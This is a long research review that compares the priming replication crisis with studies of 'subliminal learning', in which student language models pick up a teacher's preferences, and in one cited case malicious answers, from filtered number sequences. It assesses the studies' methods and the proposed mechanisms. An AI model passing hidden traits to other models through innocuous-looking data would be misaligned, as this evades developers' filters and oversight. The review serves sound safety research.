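Simmons and colleagues (2011) mainly asked authors to disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later favoured preregistration. For subliminal learning, a preregistered plan would name the traits, the number of datasets, the filter, the scoring rule and the point at which training stops. The paper could still include exploratory analyses, as long as it labelled them.

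Because experiments are cheap, a researcher could try many versions privately and then register the one that worked. Choosing the traits at random after registration would prevent most of this. For example, the researcher could settle the procedure on ten animals, register it, and then test it on twenty more drawn at random from a long list.

Cummins also recommends a specification curve, which plots the results of every reasonable version of an analysis from smallest to largest. In psychology, this usually means analysing the same data many times, because repeating the experiment in hundreds of ways is impractical. Researchers can repeat it that often with small models. Training one student for each of the 512 versions would take about 240 hours at the speed van der Weijden and colleagues achieved on consumer graphics cards, which is less than half the time they spent on their own study.

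## Repeating the experiments with other models and settings

Even a preregistered result may not appear again when another team runs the experiment. In a direct replication, researchers collect new data and follow the original procedure as closely as possible. In a conceptual replication, they test the same idea with different materials or measurements. The results may differ because of a moderator, a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. If a pill works only on an empty stomach, food is a moderator.

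Psychologists have argued about all three in connection with the 1996 walking experiment from social priming.

### The corridor experiment

Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 30 students sets of five scrambled words and asked them to make a four-word sentence from each set. For some students, the sets included words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but nothing about slowness. As each student left, an accomplice with a hidden stopwatch timed their walk down 9.75 metres of corridor. Primed students took 8.28 seconds on average and the others took 7.30. The researchers ran the experiment again with 30 new students and got averages of 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

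In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using infrared sensors to time them. Primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, so there was no sign that priming slowed them.

Doyen's group then ran a second experiment to test whether the experimenters' expectations mattered. They recruited ten experimenters and led half to expect primed participants to walk slowly and half to expect them to walk fast. The experimenters tested 50 participants and knew which ones had been primed. They timed the walks by stopwatch because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable.

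| Experimenter expected | Timed by | Primed | Not primed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slow walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Fast walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Fast walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Experimenters who expected fast walking recorded primed participants as faster, but the sensors measured no such difference, so that reversed effect came entirely from stopwatch errors. When experimenters expected slow walking, the sensors did show that primed participants were slower.

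Expectation therefore looks like a moderator, but showing that requires comparing the two priming effects, which the sensors measured as 0.43 and 0.06 seconds. The difference is 0.37 seconds, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.24 seconds. The difference is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. Doyen and colleagues report this comparison only for the stopwatch times. The case is weaker still because they assigned expectations to experimenters, and there were only ten experimenters. They found no significant similarity between participants who had the same experimenter, but with so few experimenters they could easily have missed one.

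The failure to find priming among 120 students is therefore better established than the explanation for it. The explanation also depends on whether the original experimenter could have known which students were primed. The 1996 article says that he packed the tasks in advance and picked packets at random, although Doyen and colleagues say it reports no precaution against this. However, he returned to the room when the student had finished, and Doyen's group found that a glance at the sheet was enough to identify the condition.

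### Failures published as moderators

Bargh objected that the Belgian experiment had used too many words about old age, which might have made participants aware of the theme. Doyen's group had put one in each of its 30 items, but the 1996 article lists 28 for its own 30 items, so the number of words is unlikely to explain the difference. Bargh also suggested that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. That is possible, although Doyen's group had chosen its words partly by surveying 80 people about old age.

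*Elderly Priming*, a 2026 reassessment from Replication Index, argues that the effect had been failing to replicate for years before the Brussels experiment. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues ran two experiments comparing people primed with old age to a neutral group. The effects were d = 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant, whereas the original experiments had found 1.04 and 0.79. But some of the primed participants had also judged a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, and they walked faster. The researchers presented that contrast as their discovery. They also noticed that ordinary priming had been weak, and suggested that an extra judgment task had interfered with it.

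Similarly, a 2002 paper reported that priming worked in people who were highly self-conscious, and a 2008 paper reported that it depended on the rule for when to stop working on an anagram task. Neither found a significant overall difference between primed participants and the others. Bargh later cited some of these papers in support of elderly priming.

Testing several moderators carries the same risk as testing several animals. If a prime affects nobody, a researcher who tries four moderators still has about a 19% chance of finding a significant one, and can then report that priming works in certain people. Lunbeck, reviewing a history of the field in *Science* in 2025, also points out that once priming researchers had decided that the effect depended on factors such as gender or a desire to affiliate with others, they could no longer claim that it was general.

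Replication Index goes a little too far in calling all these results failures. The 2002 paper found overall effects of 0.57 and 0.54 in small samples, which are about as consistent with Bargh's second result of 0.79 as with no effect. Replication Index's own pooled estimate from 15 tests available by 2012, corrected for unpublished results, is 0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The true effect in a new study could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.10 to 1.03. The Brussels result therefore did not conflict with the earlier evidence, which had never established the size of the effect. If the true effect was 0.42, an experiment with 30 students had about a 20% chance of a significant result, and Bargh's group had about a 4% chance of getting two in a row.

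Defenders of priming also relied on conceptual replications. *Social Priming Improves Cognitive Control in Elderly Adults*, an experimental paper from 2015, cites two psychologists who counted five other studies as successful conceptual replications of the walking experiment. A successful conceptual replication supports the theory, but researchers can blame a failed one on the new procedure and forget about it. According to Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, critics distinguished conceptual from direct replications when Bargh said that other groups had replicated his work. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, records two attempts to repeat the 1996 study, both of which failed.

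In 2012, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman urged Bargh and other leading priming researchers to settle the matter by running rigorous replications themselves. According to Replication Index, a joint study of 400 people would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.40. The researchers never ran one. Doyen's colleague Axel Cleeremans said that their group tried again with changes to meet Bargh's objections, and again found no effect.

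### The original code on three open models

Since OpenAI withdrew its training service, nobody outside the company can directly repeat the main experiments on subliminal learning. The closest to a direct replication is the work with Qwen that van der Weijden and colleagues published in September 2026.

Running the original code on the same ten animals reproduced most of the pattern. The effects for the eagle, panda and phoenix were slightly larger than in the original. The student of the dragon-loving teacher also showed a larger rise in percentage points, although the untrained model already named the dragon more often. The main exceptions were the elephant, dog and tiger, which seemed to become less popular, possibly because of a quirk in the single dataset used for each.

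The rest of the study is a series of conceptual replications. Preferences for politicians were passed on significantly more strongly than preferences for animals. Preferences for actors also seemed to be passed on more strongly, but the difference was not significant. These experiments used the same teacher system prompt and training settings, so the effect is not limited to animals.

The researchers also replaced the numbers with chess, to make the task closer to teaching a real skill. They gave the teacher the opening moves of a game, from a public database of about 3,800 openings, and asked it to add up to ten more. The filter checked that each move was in standard notation but not that it was legal. In early checks, even a teacher without a favourite animal rarely produced a fully legal continuation, so the students were learning something that only resembled chess. The students still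 picked up the teacher's preferences, though significantly less strongly than through numbers. The difference between chess and numbers was large in Qwen and small in Gemma.

In another test, the teacher wrote numbers with one, two or three digits. In Qwen, the preference passed to the student more strongly as the numbers got shorter, for every animal except the panda. Van der Weijden's group had expected the opposite, because they thought shorter numbers would leave less room for a hidden signal.

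The researchers suggest that shorter numbers concentrate the signal in fewer distinct tokens. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen very well, because Qwen splits every number into single digits and so uses the same ten digit tokens for numbers of any length. But there are fewer possible short numbers, so the student is trained on each one more often, which might make a slight bias easier to learn. A researcher could test this by keeping three-digit numbers but limiting the teacher to ten of them.

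The researchers changed only the length, so this comparison is good evidence that something about the length matters. However, all the animals at a given length share one control student, so an unusual control could shift all their results in the same direction. Repeating the test with new controls would rule that out.

Ministral, the third model, hardly changed with any kind of preference or either task. Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in another model, Llama 3.1. Van der Weijden's group suggests that developers might be able to learn to reproduce this resistance, but the group used the same learning rate and LoRA rank for all three models, and those settings may have suited Ministral badly. Several groups have reported some transfer between models from different families, usually much weaker than transfer between copies of the same model.

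### LoRA rank and learning rate

Nief and colleagues found that whether a student picks up its teacher's preference can depend on the rank of the LoRA matrices. They trained Qwen students at ranks from 1 to 512; higher ranks give training more freedom to change the model. The table shows how often the students named their teacher's favorite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
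|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

For most animals, the transfer rate rises and then falls as rank increases, a pattern that Nief's group calls an inverted U. The rank at which transfer peaks differs between animals. Someone who tested only rank 128 would have concluded that the preference for eagles transfers very well and the preference for cats does not transfer at all. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

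The effect disappeared when Nief's group used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, instead of adding LoRA matrices. The group concluded from these results that subliminal learning is "a LoRA artifact", meaning a by-product of training with LoRA.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, published in November 2026, tested that conclusion. Nief's group had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. But lower ranks need a higher learning rate, so using one rate for all of them makes the comparison unfair. The later study first used the shared rate and got the inverted U. When it then chose the best rate for each rank, the U disappeared, and the preference passed on most strongly at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank rose.

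Because reporting the best of several results exaggerates the effect, the researchers also tried choosing each learning rate by how well the student predicted number sequences it had not seen. Transfer still weakened as the rank rose for cats and dolphins, but there was little transfer at any rank for owls and dogs. So the student may pick up little of the preference at the learning rates that work best for the number task. A company that tunes its training only for the task might see less transfer than a researcher who is looking for it.

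Full fine-tuning needed more data than rank-1 LoRA to pass on the preference. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat in 3% of its answers, while a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named it in 87%. With 500,000 sequences, students picked up the preference strongly at every LoRA rank tested and with full fine-tuning. For dogs, full fine-tuning needed a million sequences. Training on the same 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect, so students seem to need new examples and not just more training.

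Other evidence also shows that LoRA is not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, reports that full fine-tuning on 100,000 number sequences passed on a preference for cats. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, full fine-tuning needed only 10,000 sequences to pass on a preference when the teachers got it from a steering vector instead of a prompt, though this test had only one training run for each animal.

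However, more data does not always increase transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that transfer grew with the amount of data in one model when the teacher had a preference for pandas, but not in some other combinations of model and animal.

### Whether "artifact" is the right word

In the corridor experiment, the faster walking that experimenters recorded by stopwatch was an artifact in the strict sense, because the sensors showed that it had not happened. Subliminal learning with LoRA is not an artifact in that sense, because the student does answer differently from a control student trained with the same LoRA settings.

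The later experiments show that the effect can happen without LoRA, so they refute the title of Nief's paper if it means that LoRA is required. But there is good evidence that, with about 10,000 number sequences and a teacher that gets its preference from a prompt, LoRA often passes the preference on and full fine-tuning usually does not. This is limited reassurance, because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA.

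Cloud's group found its strongest and most consistent effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which it trained through OpenAI's service. These results do not settle the question, because OpenAI has never disclosed how that service adjusted the weights. The results fit Nief's account if the service used LoRA but contradict it if the service used full fine-tuning. Outside researchers cannot now find out by experiment, because they would need to vary the rank in a service that no longer exists. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only open-weight models, but their paper's title is broader than that evidence.

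### Training with one prompt and testing with another

Qwen's short default system prompt begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The original experiments kept this prompt both when training the student and when asking about its favourite animal. Nief and colleagues replaced it with a version that named ChatGPT and OpenAI, or with an empty prompt. The table shows, for rank 8, how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf as their favourite.

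| Prompt during training | Asked with Qwen prompt | Asked with empty prompt | Asked with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In each column, the student trained with the matching prompt has the highest figure. Nief's group concludes that the effect depends largely on the match.

But the table is hard to interpret because the paper gives only one starting rate for the wolf, 8.9%. Compared with that rate, a student trained with the Qwen prompt and asked with the ChatGPT prompt roughly doubled its preference, to 18.8%, even though the prompts do not match. But the student trained with an empty prompt scored almost the same when asked with the ChatGPT prompt, at 18.0%. Across ranks 2 to 256, students whose prompts did not match scored 15.5 to 19.9% when asked with the ChatGPT prompt, 10.7 to 13.3%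 with the empty prompt, and 0.3 to 2.6% with the Qwen prompt. The published 8.9% is outside all three ranges.

The most likely explanation is that the prompt itself changes how often the model names the wolf, whatever the student has learned. At rank 8, the starting rates would then be roughly 1% with the Qwen prompt, 13% with the empty prompt and 18% with the ChatGPT prompt. The matching students would have gained about 20, 7 and 80 percentage points respectively, and the others almost nothing. That would make the case for matching prompts stronger than the published comparison does. This explanation is still an inference, because all these students learned from a wolf-loving teacher. Asking an untrained model and a control student the same questions under each prompt would measure the actual starting rates.

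The 97.9% result is also far from typical. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, the owl teacher's students named the owl in at most 1.5% of answers, and the cat teacher's students named the cat in at most 1.3%. A prompt naming Claude raised the owl's rate to 41.9% at its best rank, about twice the best result with the Qwen prompt, but did not raise the cat's rate. At several ranks, a gibberish prompt about ceiling fans and carburettors seemed to work better for the eagle than the Qwen prompt did. Some of these differences may again come from different starting rates. Using the same prompt in training and testing seems to help, but it does not guarantee transfer.

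Nief's group tested the role of the prompt more directly by switching the LoRA matrices on at some tokens of the input and off at others. The matrices hold what the student learned, so where they were off, the model used only its original weights. When the researchers switched the matrices on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect came back for students of cat-loving and eagle-loving teachers. When they switched the matrices on everywhere except at that word, very little of the effect remained.

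The student therefore seems to have learned to prefer cats largely when the name "Qwen" appears, as it did in every training example. With an empty prompt, training and testing still share the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Switching on the matrices only at those markers also restored the effect, and leaving the markers out of both training and testing removed it.

This is better evidence than the table of prompts alone, because the researchers intervened where they thought the effect arose. It does not prove that the effect arises only at the name. Nief and colleagues point out that changes at different tokens may interfere with one another, so some other set of tokens might also produce the effect.

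The test also suggests that a replication could fail by accident if a team trains a student with the usual Qwen prompt and then tests it with a different one. The team may find nothing and conclude that the preference did not transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues mention chat templates, which contain those markers, as one possible reason for Ministral's resistance. They could check this by giving Ministral the same named prompt in training and testing, and by trying several names.

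### What a failed repeat can show

With Qwen, three groups besides Cloud's have now trained students on number sequences from teachers with an animal preference and found that the preference clearly transferred. A failure with Ministral is therefore no reason to doubt the effect in Qwen. If subliminal learning were a false discovery, direct replications would tend to fail under the original conditions, as they did for elderly priming.

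The effect could still be real but limited to a narrow range of conditions. *Beyond Owls* (2026), which extends subliminal learning to skills and other more complex behaviours, describes its results as an existence proof and warns that the effect is "sensitive to the precise setup". But the range is not tiny. Egan and colleagues found strong transfer of all nine of their animal preferences when the teacher wrote lists of names instead of numbers. A developer cannot safely assume from the Qwen results that its own training will pass on a trait, or from the Ministral results that it will not.

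A claim that some condition prevents transfer needs its own test. Suppose a preference rises by 12 percentage points in one model and by 4 in another, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The first rise is significant and the second is not. It would be easy to report that the second model is resistant. But the two rises differ by 8 points, and the standard error of that difference is

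√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1

so the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. The data do not show that the models differ, just as the infrared times in Brussels do not clearly show that expectation changed the effect of the primes.

Testing for a moderator takes much more data than testing for the effect itself. If a condition halves the effect, the difference to detect is half as large as the original effect, and its standard error is √2 times as large. To detect that difference as reliably as the original effect, researchers would need 2² × 2 = 8 times as many datasets under each condition. Qwen and Ministral may differ enough for a smaller experiment to work, but it would still need more than one dataset for each preference.

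A fair test of Ministral's resistance would also need an obvious signal in the training data, such as some text that openly praises owls. If the student still did not come to prefer owls, the settings would be a more likely cause than any special resistance to hidden signals. Researchers should also check that the Ministral teacher, with its system prompt, says it prefers owls when asked, because otherwise it would have no owl preference to pass on.

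Trying more settings can reveal an effect that seemed absent. Cloud's group had reported that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer in Qwen, but *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found transfer at rank 1 in both of its training runs, though only within a narrow range of learning rates. A preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably. Because the researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for each animal, the kangaroo experiment needs to be repeated at that rate with fresh data from the teacher.

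The claim that every model is susceptible cannot be refuted if its supporters can always suggest another setting, such as a new learning rate for Ministral, much as Bargh could suggest another difference between New York and Brussels. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering which ranks, learning rates, prompts and amounts of data would count as a fair attempt, and accepting a null result if none of them works.

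The dispute over LoRA rank went better than the one over elderly priming because the critics tested their explanation. They reproduced the inverted U, then showed that it disappeared when they changed the learning rates. Bargh also named specific conditions in his objections, such as the number of words about old age. A priming researcher could have tested whether that number mattered by giving some students 10 such words and others 28.

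## Explanations of how traits pass between models

A known mechanism makes a disputed effect easier to believe, and should also help researchers predict where the effect will fail. Accounts of social priming made the effects sound plausible but ruled out very little. Researchers usually explained the slower walking in the corridor experiment by saying that words about old age activate a stereotype that includes slowness. They then explained faster walking as a contrast with a particular old person, and the lack of an overall effect as a sign that priming works only in certain people. If an account fits slower walking, faster walking and no change, none of those results is evidence for it.

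Researchers can intervene inside a language model far more easily than inside a participant in a priming experiment. They can remove a supposed cause of subliminal learning and check whether the preference still passes between models, so a test can clearly refute an explanation. An explanation should also predict the traits or models for which transfer will fail, because almost any explanation can be made to fit a failure that has already happened.

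### When teacher and student start from the same weights

Cloud's group proved a result about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. Before the student is trained, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately JΔ.

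The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. At the starting point, the gradient of that error is −JᵀJΔ. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, so one small step of size η changes the student's weights by

step = η JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher:

Δᵀ(step) = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

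A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student learns from. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for networks that classify images. If the teacher has taken one training step on an image, the student's first step either moves the student's scores for that image towards the correct label or leaves them unchanged.

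A made-up model with two weights and one output shows how little this guarantees. Suppose J is (2, 1) and the teacher's change is (3, −4). The teacher's output rises by 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the student's step is proportional to (4, 2). The overlap with the teacher's change is 4 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 4, which is positive, as guaranteed. But the second weight has gone up in the student and down in the teacher. If the preference for owls depended on that weight alone, it would become weaker in the student.

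The proof therefore does not imply that the student acquires any particular trait. In practice, transfer can be very specific. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested four animals on four versions of a small model. The probability of the teacher's animal rose by between 0.05 and 0.61 in all sixteen combinations, and no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.017.

The proof also doesn't imply a large effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must infer the cause of the teacher's outputs from the outputs themselves. Multiplying by JᵀJ distorts Δ because the student moves furthest in the directions that affect the outputs most. Errors that are barely detectable in one step can dominate the result after many steps. Correcting for the unequal sensitivities brought a single step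 much closer to the teacher's direction.

The proof also covers only one training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the sensitivities change during training, so later steps may not move the student toward the teacher. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

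*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined longer training in small image networks. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, one per digit, and had three spare outputs that its training ignored. The student started with the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on images of digits, it recognised 55% of them on average over 100 random seeds, compared with about 10% for guessing.

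The student's training gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The average cosine between this gradient and the direction that improves digit recognition was 0.0075, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The result shows that many tiny contributions can add up to a large effect. It does not explain why the helpful component exists, because removing whatever improves digit recognition should prevent improvement in any case.

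The proof has a more basic gap for language models. In most of the owl-preference experiments, the teacher has a system prompt but the same weights as the student. Δ is therefore zero, and the proof does not apply unless some small change in the weights would imitate the prompt. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, an unfinished blog post, raises this objection and adds that the proof doesn't explain why preferences for some animals transfer better than preferences for others.

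The best prediction the proof suggests is that traits should transfer much more weakly between models with different starting points. This has mostly held, but it doesn't help predict whether a preference for owls will transfer more strongly than a preference for elephants.

### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that a preference for owls can pass through number sequences because of how models represent their vocabulary. A model represents tens of thousands of tokens in only a few thousand internal dimensions, so raising the probability of one token tends to raise the probability of others. If "owl" and "087" are entangled in this way, a teacher model that favors owls writes 087 slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student model that learns to write 087 more often also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

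Zur's group tested the idea without any training, by telling Qwen2.5-7B to love a number and then asking for its favourite animal. Telling the model to love 087 moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers. Telling it to love 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas subliminal learning worked for 7 of the 18 in the original study.

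For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in the data from that animal's teacher than in the other datasets. Elephants were an exception, and they had also transferred poorly. Zur and colleagues suggested that transfer may fail when no number is strongly entangled with the animal, but they already had the transfer results when they proposed this. As a forecast, it would have been wrong for at least five animals, which did not transfer through training even though each had a number that worked as a prompt.

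Another difficulty is that the argument about crowded dimensions concerns single tokens, but Qwen splits 087 into three. Zur's group also thought that the signal might pass through unlikely tokens. When they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing tokens with a probability below 5%, the student's preference for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to matter but are not essential. But Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always wrote the most likely token.

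*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that a student model that has come to love cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. This is another objection to the idea that training simply makes the word "cat" more likely, because the word should then turn up in those answers too.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal in divergence tokens, the positions in the training data where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. For example, after "483, 2" an owl teacher might favour 7 where an eagle teacher would favour 1. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappeared when Schrodi's group masked these tokens so that the student did not train on them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* adds that transfer still occurred when the group excluded entangled tokens. This is strong evidence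 that transfer does not require entanglement.

The signal must lie in the differences between teachers, but those differences could have been spread across every digit as slight changes in probability that never altered a teacher's first choice. In that case, masking would have had little effect.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tests a different trait, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen, masking divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, which was within the noise. Entanglement explained this bias better than it explained animal preferences, since it predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. That may be because an answer letter is a single token.

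Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why it makes a student model prefer owls. Researchers could count these tokens before training to predict which traits will fail to transfer, but so far they have mostly used them to interpret results. For example, Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles, unlike one for cats, transferred best when the teacher's outputs were more random. They then suggested that the teachers' confidence at divergence tokens might explain the difference. Kim and Choi found some transfer to students trained only on their own writing and a judge's scores, so tokens written by a teacher cannot explain every case.

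### Steering vectors

A system prompt changes a model's internal activations as well as its text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that most of this change amounts to adding one fixed vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one. The researchers calculated the vector by averaging the difference between the model's activations with and without the prompt. Almost none of the preference passed to the student when they removed the vector from a prompted teacher as it wrote its numbers, but the preference did pass on when they added the vector to a model with no prompt.

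For each of 16 animals, they also added the vector to the untrained model and recorded how often it named the animal. This measurement comes close to forecasting transfer, because it doesn't require training a student and it correlated at 0.75 across animals with the preferences of students trained separately. The vectors for raccoon, rabbit, giraffe and frog had no effect on the model's answers, and none of those preferences transferred.

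The peacock did not fit the pattern because its vector worked well, but the student acquired no preference for peacocks after two passes through the data. The preference appeared after ten passes, and the researchers counted this as agreement. A fair test would give every animal ten passes, and the researchers acknowledge that their results were less clear with training that long. The giraffe is also a problem because Egan's group found that a preference for giraffes did transfer in the same model when the teacher wrote lists of names. A vector measured on number sequences may therefore not predict what happens with other data.

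Zhao and Zhong compared several explanations on equal terms. They took measurements that don't require a trained student and correlated them with their tables of how much each teacher strengthened each of 30 traits in its students. The ranges below cover colours, cities, animals and trees.

| Measurement | Students trained on written numbers | Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for single tokens |
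|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the teacher's vector | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Similarity of the two traits' effects on the output | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Information in entangled tokens | −0.13 to 0.06 | 0.08 to 0.44 |

The steering vector was the best predictor in both settings. Entanglement was nearly useless with two-digit numbers and somewhat better with single tokens. This is the strongest evidence that steering vectors are useful for forecasting, because another group obtained it with many more traits. Even so, a correlation of 0.35 explains only about 12% of the variation.

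*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* conflicts with this account, because its students imitated a steering vector only when the teacher was steered with one instead of prompted. Part of the conflict may come from how the paper defined its vector, which it derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats" and not from the teacher's prompt. But an attempt to train a steering vector directly on data from prompted teachers also failed. The paper used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1, while the steering-vector study used mainly Qwen, so the result may depend on the model.

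### Drift along a trait direction

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tried to connect single sequences to the student's final preference. They score each sequence by its preference gap:

gap = log P(sequence | owl prompt) − average log P(sequence | neutral prompts)

The average gap over everything an owl teacher writes cannot be negative, although single sequences often have negative gaps. Training on a sequence should push the student along a trait direction by an amount that depends partly on the sequence's gap and partly on noise. According to the accompanying theorem, the student drifts towards the trait if the accumulated signal exceeds the accumulated noise. The theorem comes close to restating the idea, so the measurements matter more.

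For single sequences, the gap correlated only weakly with the immediate change in the student, at 0.05 to 0.27. Liu's team then sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between average gap and drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over a group removes much of the noise, so a higher correlation is expected. With only ten students, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

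They also added a penalty whenever the student drifted outside a narrow band, measuring drift by the probability that the student gave to trait-related answers on a fixed set of questions. In Qwen, this cut the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and the rate of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, accuracy fell by about four percentage points in the animal experiments. These results are weaker evidence for the mechanism than they seem, because penalising a rise in trait-related answers is close to training the student directly not to prefer owls.

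Transfer between different models was a harder test of the account. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma each write 40,000 sequences. Each student model scored the sequences from every source, then trained on the 10,000 with the largest gaps.

| Numbers written by | Qwen student names owl | Llama student names owl | Gemma student names owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
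| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

In five of the six pairings of different models, the chosen sequences had a larger average gap than those from the student's own model. Judging by the gap, transfer should have been strong, but there was hardly any. Liu's group then found that these students often began to drift in the right direction but did not continue. That explanation may be correct, but they arrived at it only after seeing transfer fail. The gap was a better guide within Qwen, where owl transfer fell sharply from the groups of sequences with large gaps to those with small ones. In Llama, only the group with the largest gaps kept an advantage.

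### Features that share dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions if the features overlap, which is called superposition. Features for numbers and animals may then share dimensions by accident, so that training on one affects the other. Entangled tokens would be an example of this overlap at the model's output.

*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* tests this in toy networks with 20 features and 5 internal dimensions. When many features are active at once, the teacher network represents only five of them, without overlap. When features are rarely active together, it represents more, and their representations overlap. A student network then trains on the teacher's outputs for every feature except one. The student learned nothing about the missing feature when there was no overlap, but learned it as strongly as the teacher had when overlap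 was heavy.

In a harder version, the student trained only on extra outputs that had not been trained in the teacher. It recovered 30 to 50% of the strength of the teacher's representations when overlap was high, and nothing recognisable when there was no overlap.

The idea implies that transfer should vanish without overlap, and in these experiments it did, which meets the demand for a forecast. But nobody can switch off superposition in a large language model to repeat the test. The post instead compares two sizes of Gemma 2 and reports transfer in the larger model but not the smaller one. Larger models are thought to have more superposition, but results from two models can differ for many other reasons.

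*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* comes closer to a test in real models. It added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the link between owls and numbers if the link comes from meaning, but strengthen it if the link comes from accidental connections, because noise should create more of them. Over ten seeds, noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is one of the better experiments on the question because the two explanations implied opposite results. It shows that accidental connections can carry a preference, though not that they carry all of it in an ordinary model.

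### Toy networks and the role of LoRA

The digit-network experiments updated all the weights, without LoRA, and the students still acquired the teacher's ability, so subliminal learning does not always require LoRA. This result is much weaker evidence about whether LoRA causes the effect in a language model trained on 10,000 number sequences.

The two experiments differ in several ways that might matter. Kitkana and Arora's network has about 270,000 weights, while Qwen has more than seven billion. The digit student trains on its teacher's exact output values for 60,000 images, but the Qwen student trains only on the numbers its teacher generated. The digit teacher learned a whole skill starting from random weights, whereas Qwen's owl teacher was only given a prompt.

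Results from toy networks can carry over badly to language models, as shown by the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Cloud's group found that its small networks passed on traits with any optimiser it tried, even after one step of plain gradient descent. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, language models trained with plain gradient descent learned the number task but did not pick up the preference. A few weights with very large gradients dominated each step, which kept the models from learning the trait. Transfer appeared with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each weight. The paper also reports a failed attempt to reproduce another group's success with carefully tuned plain gradient descent.

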